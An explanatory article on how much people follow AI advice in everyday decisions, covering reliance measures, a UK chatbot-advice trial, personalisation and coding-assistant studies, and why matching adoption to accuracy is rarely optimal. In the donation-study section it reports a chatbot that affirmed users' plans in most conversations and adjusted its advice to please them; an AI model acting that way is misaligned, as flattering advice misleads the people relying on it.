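# Over-reliance on AI advice in low-stakes decisions: is a high rate of adoption calibrated?

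## What does it mean to rely on AI advice, and when is reliance calibrated?

Reliance on AI advice is the extent to which people act on what an AI system suggests. People over-rely on an AI when following it less would serve their own aims better, and under-rely when following it more would. Engineers and psychologists worked on both problems in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See describe the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground because its navigation system had malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. They also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits.

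In a smaller, everyday case, a traveller is choosing between a slow direct train and a faster route with a change. She leans towards the direct train. That is her initial answer, meaning what she would choose, or did choose, before seeing the AI's advice. She asks a chatbot, which recommends the route with the change. If she takes it, she has adopted the advice. The stakes are what she loses if she follows the advice and it is wrong, perhaps a missed connection and half an hour on a platform. She could check the timetable herself, and the two minutes this takes are the checking cost. Feedback is whatever she learns afterwards about whether the advice was right. Often she learns nothing, because she never finds out how the other journey would have gone.

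### Trust and reliance

How much the traveller trusts the chatbot is separate from whether she follows its advice. Lee and See describe a chain in which beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the action. For a question like the one about the train, the part of trust that can be correct or mistaken is the underlying belief about how often the chatbot gets such things right. Over-trust means believing an AI is more accurate than it is, whereas over-reliance is something a person does.

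Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Lee and See mention operators who trust a machine and mean to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the wish to save time, reduce one's workload or explore what a system can do also influences whether people rely on it. They nonetheless describe over-reliance as the behavioural consequence of excessive trust. Excessive trust is probably the most common cause, but by their own account it cannot be the only one. A traveller with a dying phone may follow a chatbot that she thinks is right six times in ten. If it is right that often, she has not over-trusted it.

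*Trust and Reliance in XAI*, a 2022 paper on explainable AI (XAI), recommends measuring trust, which is subjective, with questionnaires, and measuring reliance by observing behaviour. A high adoption rate alone is therefore not evidence that people believe the AI is accurate.

Many studies use "over-reliance" in a second sense, to mean how often people follow wrong advice, and this affects how to read their results. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 13 report over-reliance in this sense and 8 report under-reliance, meaning how often people reject right advice. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) calls this outcome-graded reliance and objects to it. Suppose a person is right 60 percent of the time at some task and the AI is right 99.999 percent of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI in a rare case where it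 is wrong. An outcome-graded measure counts this as over-reliance, although following the AI was plainly sensible. The paper prefers a strategy-graded definition, under which accepting advice is appropriate when the AI can be expected to do better than the person would.

Counting outcomes can even make under-reliance look like over-reliance. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, describe experiments in which people with an AI did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little. Yet most of their losses came from accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues instead compare people with an ideally rational decision-maker who sees the same information, and count it as over-reliance only when people follow the AI more often than that decision-maker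 would.

This comes closer to the sense of serving one's own aims, but falls short if accuracy is the only payoff. A traveller who would rather lose ten minutes occasionally than look up every connection may be serving her aims quite well.

### Adoption rate and reliance level

The adoption rate is the share of all an AI's suggestions that a person ends up following, including those she would have chosen anyway. The reliance level is the share she follows among the suggestions that differ from her initial answer. Guo and colleagues, from whom the second term comes, write it as a conditional probability:

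reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer, given that AI's answer ≠ initial answer)

They leave out cases of agreement because reliance has no meaning there. If the traveller already wanted the route with the change and the chatbot recommends it, nobody can tell whose judgement she followed.

Take 100 suggestions. A person already agrees with 50 of them, and of the other 50 she adopts 20. She ends up following 70 of 100, an adoption rate of 70 percent. Her reliance level is 20 out of 50, or 40 percent. In general, if *a* is the share of suggestions she already agrees with and *r* is her reliance level, then

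adoption rate = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r*

which here gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. (The formula assumes that people keep an answer the AI has just confirmed.) Very different people can arrive at the same adoption rate:

| Already agrees with | Adopts among the rest | Adoption rate | Reliance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 of 100 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 0% |
| 50 of 100 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 40% |
| 10 of 100 | 60 of 90 | 70% | 67% |

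The person in the top row never changes their mind because of the AI, while the person in the bottom row does so in two thirds of disagreements. On easy questions, people and a competent AI will mostly give the same answer, so the adoption rate will be high even if nobody considers the advice.

Published figures on reliance do not always make clear what they measure. Raees and Papangelis found 8 studies that use an "agreement fraction", the percentage of decisions in which people agree with the AI, and 8 that use a "switch fraction", the percentage in which people change their initial decision after seeing the AI's advice. Neither fraction shows whether the advice was good, and researchers have built finer measures that account for this.

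The word "adoption" can also mislead. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the choice to consult an AI tool regularly, and uses "reliance" for the rate at which people replace their initial judgement with the AI's. A doctor who opens a diagnostic tool every morning and overrules it every time has, by these definitions, adopted it without relying on it.

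### The judge-advisor experiment

To measure how much people rely on AI advice, a researcher has to know what they would have answered without it. The standard method comes from research on advice between humans, where it is called the judge-advisor system. The "judge" gives an answer, sees an adviser's answer, and then gives a final one. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covers 143 studies and describes the typical laboratory version. Participants answer a set of numerical questions, see the opinion of one or more anonymous peers whether they want it or not, and revise their answers. Each decision takes minutes, and often the only consequence is a payment for good performance. Most of this research is in effect about low-stakes decisions, whether or not the researchers intended it to be.

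When answers are numerical, researchers can measure how far people move toward the advice, not just whether they switch. The "weight of advice" is the distance from the initial answer to the final one, divided by the distance from the initial answer to the advice. If the traveller guesses that a journey takes 40 minutes, then changes her answer to 50 after seeing the chatbot's estimate of 60, the weight is 10/20, or 0.5.

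Studies of AI advice use the same three steps, with an AI in place of the peer. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for instance, participants read a profile of a person, made a two-way prediction and rated their confidence, saw an AI's prediction with an explanation, and then predicted again. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants decide before they see the advice. Guo and colleagues favor this order because it stops participants from anchoring on the AI and neglecting their own view. It is also a weakness for studying everyday advice, because many people presumably open a chatbot with no answer in mind, and making them form one first changes how they decide.

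Research on AI advice often describes people's errors as algorithm aversion or automation bias. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to ignore or avoid a machine's advice even when it is accurate. The name comes from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey on people who avoided algorithms after seeing them make mistakes. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to follow a system's output instead of checking it, often because people believe the system is superior. Both are explanations of behaviour, and a reliance level of 40 percent isn't evidence of either unless we know how good the AI is compared with the person.

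People can also reject good advice without having seen the AI make a mistake. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave people a series of personal-finance decisions and AI advice that was always appropriate. Participants never learned whether they or the AI had been right. Those who considered themselves experts still accepted the advice less and less as the decisions went on. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the growing burden of reconciling each recommendation with one's own judgement.

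### What "calibrated" can mean

In its strict sense, "calibration" applies to trust. Lee and See define it as the correspondence between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023), a survey of 96 studies, describes it as a match between perceived and actual trustworthiness. Its example of a mismatch is a driver who relies on a navigation system even where it is clearly inappropriate.

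Once people start to speak of calibrated *adoption*, the meaning is no longer settled. At least three things could be meant:

1. The adoption rate equals the AI's accuracy: it is right on 70 suggestions in 100, and the person follows 70 in 100.
2. The person's belief about the AI's accuracy is correct: she thinks it is right 70 times in 100, and it is.
3. The person follows the AI where it is right and not where it is wrong.

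The traveller may know how often the chatbot is right about trains without knowing whether today's answer is wrong. Even if she follows its advice as often as it is right, she may be following some wrong suggestions and rejecting some right ones. Whether she should aim to match the two rates is a separate question.

Discrimination is the ability to follow right advice more often than wrong advice. Lee and See had already described two similar properties of trust, which they list alongside calibration. Resolution is how finely a person's trust separates more capable from less capable automation, and specificity is how far trust attaches to particular parts of a system. A traveller whose trust is specific might rely on a chatbot for which lines run between two cities but doubt what it says about this Sunday's engineering works.

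Guo and colleagues argue that separating correct belief from discrimination is useful in practice because failures in each have different remedies. Someone who is wrong about the AI's overall accuracy may only need to be told the figure. Someone who knows the figure but still follows the AI in the wrong cases may need a stronger incentive to look closely, or a better display of the information.

### Low stakes and right answers

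A decision is low-stakes when the possible loss is small, the person can reverse the choice, and a mistake takes little effort to fix. Taking the slower train is low-stakes if another leaves in twenty minutes, but not if it is the last train of the night, even though the wording of the question and the chatbot's answer might be identical. Stakes depend on the person's situation, not the topic, so a study cannot establish them by labelling a domain "travel" or "shopping".

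A low-stakes decision still has something at stake. Wischnewski and colleagues note that trust has no role where the outcome is certain or irrelevant, because nobody is then at risk. Raees and Papangelis contrast avoiding an unprofessional email to one's boss, which is worth some thought, with judging the sentiment of a tweet, which hardly is. They add that the effort needed to reach a correct decision also affects how much people rely on the AI. That effort varies independently of the stakes. A train time is easy to check, but the only sure way to find out whether a restaurant will suit you may be to eat there.

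The restaurant raises another difficulty because choosing one is a matter of taste, like choosing the more pleasant route, and the right choice for one traveller can be wrong for another. Most of the measures described so far need a question with a correct answer, even one that nobody could have known beforehand, such as which train will arrive first when there are delays. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have mostly studied these measures on classification tasks with a fixed right answer, which the output of generative AI often lacks. Ibrahim and colleagues extend the concern to life choices, creative decisions and ethical judgements, where over-reliance is harder to detect.

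People may also want something other than a recommendation to follow when they seek advice on such matters. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) showed 121 participants eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. Three AI advisers replied to each. One matched the participant's measured values in both its recommendation and its reasons, one only in its recommendation, and one only in its reasons. Participants most often preferred to consult the third adviser (40 percent of choices), which argued from their own values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured. Accuracy has no obvious meaning for a choice like that, and without it there is no standard for judging whether an adoption rate or a belief is calibrated.

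## How much AI advice do people follow in everyday matters?

The clearest evidence for a figure near 70 percent comes from a British trial, in which about three quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot said some weeks later that they had followed its advice. Logs of real use show lower acceptance rates, from about 5 to about 50 percent. The rate depends on what researchers count, so 70 percent does not describe how often people follow AI advice in general.

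### The UK trial

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a trial of 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. Each participant chose health, careers or relationships and answered 16 questions, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or found their job boring, to help them settle on a problem. They then talked for 20 minutes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models when the trial ran in July 2025.

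The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight, people discussed personal problems, and each condition used a different combination of three features in the chatbot's instructions: an emphasis on safe practice, an emphasis on specific and actionable advice, and access to the participant's personal details. The ninth was a control group, in which people chatted about a hobby or interest and the chatbot was instructed only to keep to that subject. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told them to treat its advice with caution.

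About 95 percent of participants came back two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice. Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6 percent said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5 percent in the hobby group.

The rates also varied by topic. People reported following the advice in 73.0 percent of cases for health, 70.5 percent for relationships and 64.8 percent for careers. Only the difference between health and careers is statistically reliable. All three figures are lower than the overall 75.6 percent, and Luettgau and colleagues do not explain why, so the differences between topics are probably a better guide than the levels.

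Of the three features the study varied, only giving the chatbot personal details made a reliable difference, raising reported following from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. People were also more likely to report following advice that had surprised them, and younger people, religious believers and experienced chatbot users followed advice more often than others did. These last results are correlations, because the study did not vary surprise or these personal characteristics.

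Following the advice brought no particular benefit. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby, and this difference was gone by the follow-up. People who followed the advice reported more improvement than people who did not, but the same was true in the hobby group. Perhaps people who were ready to change something in their lives were more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better. The result is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, because a good suggestion, such as going to bed at a fixed time, may not shift a well-being score built from 90 questionnaire items.

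### Did people ignore the stakes?

Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users "did not calibrate their reliance on this advice to the stakes involved". They use "calibrate" to describe behaviour, meaning that people followed the advice about as often when more was at risk. This is the trial's most worrying claim, and it rests on two measures.

The severity measure combines the participant's own rating of the problem with an AI grader's reading of the conversation. People were most likely to say they had followed the advice when their problem was of intermediate severity and least likely when it was very severe, though 62 percent of those with very severe problems still said they had.

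Luettgau and colleagues also measured the stakes of the advice itself. AI graders picked the most important piece of advice in each conversation and rated how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out. The researchers combined these ratings into one score and found no reliable relation between that score and whether people followed the advice. Even when the stakes were high or very high, more than 60 percent of people reported following it.

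There are several reasons to doubt that this shows indifference to stakes:

- **Nobody varied the stakes.** People brought their own problems, and Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting correlations cannot show what caused people to follow advice. Someone whose job is making them miserable may receive weightier advice and also have a stronger reason to act on it. That extra motivation could cancel out extra caution.
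- **The range was narrow.** By the paper's own description, most participants raised relatively low-stakes issues. At the very top of the scale there were groups of five people or fewer, too small to plot.
- **The estimate is not clearly zero.** It points towards less following as stakes rise, and its 95 percent interval runs from −0.17 to 0.01. This is a failure to detect a difference, which is weaker than evidence that there is none.
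- **The graders and the participants may have had different advice in mind.** Suppose the chatbot suggests changing career and also updating a CV. The grader rates the career change. The participant updates the CV and truthfully reports having followed the advice, and the data then contain a case of someone following high-stakes advice.

Participants also had very little bad advice to resist. A separate AI model, trained on ratings by clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors, screened every message before participants saw it, and the system replaced any message flagged as harmful with a new one. The researchers reviewed the flagged messages by hand and judged 0.09 percent of everything the chatbot had written to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such message. Flags were no more common in higher-stakes conversations.

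If high-stakes advice was about as safe as low-stakes advice, people were not obviously wrong to follow both at similar rates, although a larger possible loss can itself be a reason for caution. Harmless advice can also be useless, and the trial did not measure how often the advice was right. The standard of harm is also somewhat uncertain, because the professionals who rated example answers for the filter's training data showed only slight to fair agreement.

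Other evidence suggests that people hold back when an AI takes on a larger role. Park and colleagues had participants choose between three advisers on everyday dilemmas, and also asked which adviser they would use for new tasks. Participants chose none of the advisers 12 percent of the time when the task was only to consult one, and 38 percent of the time when the adviser would act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, and giving up control is not quite the same as having more to lose. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people let an AI do whatever it offers to do.

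The evidence still supports the narrower conclusion that, where most problems were modest and most advice was safe, people were not much less likely to follow higher-stakes suggestions than lower-stakes ones.

### What the 75 percent leaves open

The 75.6 percent is neither an adoption rate nor a reliance level in the senses defined earlier, because it is a share of people and not of suggestions. A 20-minute conversation can contain many suggestions, and following one of them may have been enough for a participant to answer yes. Suppose a conversation contains five suggestions and people follow each with a probability of 25 percent, independently of the others. The share who follow at least one is then

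1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.76

So people could ignore three quarters of the chatbot's suggestions and still produce almost exactly the trial's headline figure. The data offer weak evidence of this, since people whose conversations were denser in advice were more likely to report following it, but this is only a correlation.

The adoption rates are also self-reported. Participants had to remember a conversation from weeks before, and Luettgau and colleagues note that they may have misremembered or given the answer that sounded better. The error could be large, because almost 60 percent of the hobby group said they had followed the advice of a chatbot that had not been told to give any. Some of them surely had, since that chatbot still made about 0.4 suggestions per exchange, but others may have just been agreeable. If people were equally agreeable in both groups, the 16-point gap between them is unaffected,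 but the 75.6 percent figure is too high.

The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody knows what participants would have done without the advice. A person who picks sleep as her problem may already be planning to give up late coffee. If 60 percent of participants would have taken the same step anyway, the advice changed what about 16 of the remaining 40 in every 100 did, or 39 percent. If only 20 percent would have done so, it changed what about 56 of the remaining 80 did, or 70 percent. Both figures assume that the advice discouraged nobody from a step they would otherwise have taken. Participants tended to follow surprising advice, which is some evidence that they weren't merely doing what they had planned, but it doesn't show how many would have taken the same step without the advice.

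The trial had no comparison group with the same problems and no adviser. The hobby group cannot fill that role, because its members received different advice on a different subject. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), an analysis of people and AI systems deciding together, shows how an unadvised group can help when nobody recorded people's initial answers. If 40 percent of an unadvised group choose differently from the AI, and only 20 percent of an advised group do, then the advice has changed the choices of half the people who would otherwise have differed from the AI.

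The 75 percent figure is therefore compatible with both good judgement and blind trust. Suppose a chatbot advises two people who sleep badly to avoid coffee in the hours before bed. The first tries it because it seems plausible and easy to try, the second because the chatbot said so. At the follow-up, both report that they followed the advice. If the chatbot told them to stop taking a prescribed medicine, the first would refuse and the second would comply, but the researchers designed their filter to block that kind of advice. The behaviour of the quarter of participants who did not follow the advice is just as ambiguous, since they may have considered and rejected it or may have forgotten it.

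### Repeated advice from a chatbot that knows you

People who use a chatbot regularly might treat its advice differently from people who use it once. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For one group the chatbot started afresh each day, for a second it had a summary of the earlier conversations, and for a third it had a profile drawn from a long questionnaire. After every session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that they would act on that day's advice.

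On the first day, both personalised groups were less willing to act on the advice than the control group, by 0.34 and 0.39 points. In the UK trial, personal details had the opposite effect. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that seems to know something about you can feel presumptuous at first. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember on day one. As they point out in a note, it had the same personalisation instructions as the questionnaire group's chatbot, and the wording of those instructions may have mattered. Personalisation evidently has no single effect on whether people follow advice, and the two studies differ in their chatbots, topics and what they asked people to report.

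Willingness to act then rose in all three groups, by about 0.08 points a session. People also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, but their ratings of how appropriately it behaved stayed flat. Akbulut and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was good, so the increases could be over-trust building up or people learning what a useful tool can do.

Saying that one would act on advice is some way from acting on it, and the study has one behavioural test. On the last day participants had to list up to 20 uses for a paperclip. They could earn 10 cents for each physically possible use and a further 2 dollars if every use on the list was possible. An AI assistant offered 20 ready-made suggestions, ten of them supposedly impossible, such as slicing loaves of bread or extending a wifi signal. (The line is debatable in places. The "impossible" list includes replacing a compass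 needle, which a magnetised paperclip can do.)

Neither personalised group accepted more of the impossible suggestions than the control group. The memory group accepted about half a suggestion more from the possible ones, but this comparison was exploratory, and Akbulut and colleagues did not correct it for multiple tests. If the difference is real, the memory group followed the AI more without making more mistakes as a result.

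In the same study, questionnaires alone would have missed a change in people's behavior. The three groups gave similar answers when asked how deep or intimate their conversations had been. But in the chat logs, the number of personal details people disclosed grew faster in the memory group than in the control group. These results do not strictly conflict, because a count of details does not measure intimacy.

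### Rating advice highly without acting on it

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision they could observe directly. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and chose how much of the prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision. Before choosing, some participants discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some had no adviser. Those with an adviser stated a provisional amount before the conversation.

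Participants rated the AI above the human advisers on seven-point scales, both for trustworthiness (5.6 against 4.4) and for how convincing its advice was (5.0 against 3.5). Yet the amounts they gave did not differ reliably, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 with no advice. The amount people provisionally chose strongly predicted what they finally gave. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a pension experiment, where how far people ended up from the AI's recommendation depended mostly on how far from it they had started.

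The experiment shows that a large difference in trust need not produce a detectable difference in behaviour. It doesn't rule out that the AI influenced people. The statistical support for "no difference" between AI advice and no advice is weak, and the averages could be similar even if individuals moved in opposite directions.

One possible explanation is that the AI usually affirmed what people were already inclined to do. It did so in 87 percent of conversations, compared with 47 percent for human advisers, and it never openly challenged anyone. When Maier and colleagues asked the model the donation question directly, 20 times, it allocated the entire £97 to charity each time. In the conversations where it named a figure, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisers' £35.90. Maier and colleagues think the model had adjusted its advice to suit the person it was talking to.

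Advice that matches what people already planned to do also inflates self-reports of following advice. If a woman plans to give £30, the AI tells her that £30 sounds reasonable, and she gives £30, she could honestly tell a researcher three weeks later that she had followed its advice.

### What the logs show

Logs don't depend on people remembering accurately or answering politely, but they exist mainly where people accept advice on a screen. A company can record whether a programmer accepts a suggested line of code, but usually not whether someone follows advice to go to bed earlier. Most of the logged evidence therefore comes from programming, which is at best loosely similar to everyday advice.

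Coding assistants show a suggestion in grey text as the developer types, and a single keystroke accepts it. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which developers rejected about 70 percent of the suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant. This is nearly the reverse of the result in the UK trial. In the paper's own analysis of 66,329 logged interactions at a large technology company, a developer's past acceptance rate was one of the best predictors of whether they would accept a suggestion. Developers sometimes accept code and then rewrite it, so a logged acceptance doesn't always mean they kept the suggestion as written.

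How an assistant presents its suggestions can also greatly affect how often people accept them. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes an assistant that first showed suggestions immediately, then after a fixed delay, and finally after a delay adapted to the programmer's behaviour. Acceptance rose from 4.9 percent to 15.4 percent and then to 18.6 percent. The phases ran one after another, so something else may have changed too, but the most likely explanation is that programmers had fewer badly timed suggestions to dismiss.

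Ordinary chat logs raise the question of what counts as acceptance in the first place. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examines 395 moments in real conversations when an assistant proposed how it would proceed with a task. These are proposals about the assistant's own next step, not advice for the user to carry out. Users explicitly agreed to 7.3 percent of them, and to another 2.0 percent in part. In 41.3 percent of cases they simply carried on in the proposed direction. Whether one counts silence of that kind as acceptance moves the rate from under 10 percent to about 51 percent:

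| Share of | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|
| People who said they had followed advice on a personal problem | 75.6% | Luettgau and colleagues |
| People who said they had followed advice after a chat about hobbies | 59.5% | Luettgau and colleagues |
| Assistant's proposals that users accepted, explicitly or by carrying on | 50.6% | *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* |
| Assistant's proposals that users accepted explicitly, in full or in part | 9.4% | *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* |
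| Code suggestions accepted, with adaptive timing | 18.6% | *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* |
| Code suggestions accepted, with no delay | 4.9% | *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* |

Participants in the UK trial chose a problem, talked about it for 20 minutes and then had weeks to act on any part of the advice. Programmers see suggestions they did not ask for, often in the middle of a thought, and each one they ignore lowers the acceptance rate. A programmer may accept one suggestion in twenty and still trust the assistant a good deal, so these figures don't show that programmers are more sceptical of AI than people with trouble sleeping.

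## If an AI is right 70 percent of the time, should people follow it 70 percent of the time?

In general, they should not. If a person can't tell right suggestions from wrong ones, she gets the most correct answers by following every suggestion when the AI is more accurate than she is, and none when it is less accurate. Following a 70-percent-accurate AI 70 percent of the time is best only for someone who can tell almost perfectly which suggestions are right.

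### Acceptance above accuracy

The idea that the two rates should match appears in research on reliance. Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) compare chatbots and dashboards for industrial decision-makers in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*. Among the criteria they say researchers use is that reliance is excessive when people accept suggestions more often than the system is right. They also note that the field has not agreed on what the acceptance rate should be.

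Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the same criterion and explain where it comes from. Suppose an AI advises on ten yes-or-no decisions and is right on seven. Someone who overrides it fewer than three times must be accepting at least one wrong suggestion. Someone who overrides it more than three times must be rejecting at least one right one. A perfect score is therefore possible only at an adoption rate of 70 percent, so they call anything higher over-reliance and anything lower under-reliance. (This differs from both senses of over-reliance used so far, following wrong advice and following an AI more than serves one's own aims.)

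The arithmetic is correct, but it describes a perfect decision-maker. Schoeffer and colleagues themselves point out that a perfect score also requires accepting the right seven suggestions out of ten. If a person can't tell which seven are right, she has no particular reason to accept seven.

### One hundred disagreements

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 questions with two options each, such as which of two trains will arrive first, and the AI is right on 70 of them. The person's initial answer is then right on the other 30. Because every suggestion differs from her initial answer, her adoption rate and her reliance level are the same number. Here are five ways she might respond:

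| What she does | Right suggestions followed | Wrong suggestions followed | Adoption rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 70 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 100% | 70 |
| Follows 70 at random | 49 of 70 | 21 of 30 | 70% | 58 |
| Follows 70, choosing fairly well | 53 of 70 | 17 of 30 | 70% | 66 |
| Follows 70, choosing as badly as possible | 40 of 70 | 30 of 30 | 70% | 40 |
| Follows exactly the right ones | 70 of 70 | 0 of 30 | 70% | 100 |

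She answers correctly when she follows a right suggestion or rejects a wrong one. If she follows 70 of the 100 suggestions at random, she gets 49 + 9 = 58 right.

A person who follows 70 percent of the AI's suggestions can get anywhere from 40 to 100 answers right, depending on which ones she follows. If she follows 76 percent of the right suggestions and 57 percent of the wrong ones, she is somewhat able to tell right suggestions from wrong ones, but she still does worse than if she had followed them all. Yet following every suggestion is the only policy in the table that counts as over-reliance under the acceptance-above-accuracy rule.

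Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, had made the same point with an AI that is right two thirds of the time. If people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anything from 33 to 100 percent. They add that this range is widest when the adoption rate equals the AI's accuracy. So the rule recommends one of the adoption rates from which we can infer least about how well someone is doing.

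An adoption rate can at least show when a person follows the AI too rarely to match its accuracy. If the AI were right on 90 of the 100 questions and the person followed it on 70, her best possible score would be 80, which is worse than if she had always followed it. Schoeffer and colleagues show that a person will do worse than the AI alone if her adoption rate is below twice the AI's accuracy minus 100 percent. That limit is 40 percent for an AI that is right 70 percent of the time and 70 percent for one that is right 85 percent of the time, so a person who follows 70 percent of the advice is certain to do worse than the AI if it is right more than 85 percent of the time.

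Raees and Papangelis argue that people who follow every suggestion from an accurate system are merely complying with it, even if their results improve. They have a point if we want to know whether people are exercising judgement, and someone who accepts everything has no protection if the AI gets worse. But if a person cannot tell good suggestions from bad, rejecting 30 of them does not give her judgement, and in the example it leaves her with 12 fewer correct answers.

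### Probability matching

*A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making* describes a simple experiment, studied by psychologists since the 1940s, in which people do something similar to following 70 suggestions at random. In each round, the participant predicts whether a light will flash on the left or the right of a screen. A computer picks the side at random, with fixed odds.

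Probability matching means choosing each option in proportion to its odds. *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy* (Saldana, Claidière and colleagues, 2022) works through odds of 70 to 30. Always choosing the likelier option, which psychologists call maximising, is right 70 percent of the time. Matching is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of the time, the same as the person who follows 70 suggestions at random.

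People may match because it is the first strategy that comes to mind, and they need to stop and think to see that maximising is better. In line with this, people maximise more when an experimenter mentions the strategy, and many of those who match can identify maximising as the better strategy afterwards. People may also match because they are looking for a pattern. Those who match in a random sequence do better than others when a sequence does have a pattern, and people maximise more when they know that the sequence is random. But pattern search can't explain all matching, because people also match when they see only totals and make all their predictions at once.

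Saldana and colleagues tested adults and Guinea baboons. Each adult made 240 paid predictions. With two shapes to choose from, one of which paid off 70 percent of the time, participants at first matched that rate, picking it about 70 percent of the time, but they picked it significantly more often by halfway through. With three shapes, which made patterns harder to look for, they moved further towards maximising, or always picking the shape most likely to pay off. The baboons maximised in both versions, as long as wrong choices went unrewarded. Saldana and colleagues conclude that people match when looking for a pattern takes little effort, and that matching is not a fixed habit.

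People also match when they respond to machines. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, found that about 90 percent of participants responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which they expected them to be genuine. The other 10 percent or so responded to all of the alarms or none. Alarms differ somewhat from advice, because ignoring a genuine alarm usually does more harm than responding to a false one, so the best response rate depends on the harm from each mistake as well as the odds that an alarm is genuine.

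If people match partly because they are looking for a pattern, matching is less foolish with AI advice than with flashing lights, because an AI's errors often have a pattern and the lights don't. A chatbot might be reliable about trains on weekdays and poor on Sundays with engineering works, and a traveller could discover this by sometimes going against its advice. She would need feedback to do so, which participants in these experiments get after every prediction but travellers often don't get.

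Telling people how accurate an AI is may not change how they use it. The experiment in *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) suggests that an overall accuracy figure does little to change how people revise their beliefs after an AI recommendation if they already have a roughly correct idea of the AI's accuracy.

### When picking and choosing pays

We can work out how good a person's choices must be for selective following to beat following everything. Take only the cases in which she and the AI disagree, with two options each. Let *p* be the AI's accuracy in these cases, *h* the rate at which she follows right advice, and *f* the rate at which she follows wrong advice. Her accuracy is then

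*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)

The first part is right advice that she follows and the second is wrong advice that she rejects. Following everything gives an accuracy of *p*. Selective following is better when the sum is greater than *p*, which rearranges to

(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) > *p*(1 − *h*)

The left side is the share of cases in which she rejects wrong advice, and the right side is the share in which she rejects correct advice. This means more than half of the suggestions she rejects must be wrong. The person in the example who chose fairly well rejected 17 correct suggestions and 13 wrong ones, so she got four fewer answers right than if she had followed every suggestion.

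This condition becomes harder to meet as the AI improves, because wrong suggestions become rarer. Suppose a person rejects half of all wrong advice. If the AI is right in 70 percent of disagreements, she does better than she would by following everything as long as she rejects less than about 21 percent of right advice. If the AI is right in 90 percent, that limit falls below 6 percent. This calculation counts only correct answers. Including the effort of checking advice would favor following everything even more.

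With more than two options, the AI and the person can both be wrong, so rejecting bad advice doesn't guarantee a right answer. If *u* is the chance that her own answer is right when the AI's is wrong, the left side of the condition becomes (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*) × *u*. If *u* is one half, she needs to reject two wrong suggestions to make up for each right one she rejects.

*When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 2013) makes a similar calculation for earlier expert systems. Its hypothetical user is right 60 percent of the time on her own and has an aid that is right 70 percent of the time. She considers every piece of advice but can't tell good from bad, so she accepts half of it and works out her own answer for the rest. Because she has used up time on the advice, she is right in only 40 percent of the cases where she rejects it. Her overall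 accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 55 percent, below the 60 percent she would have reached without the aid.

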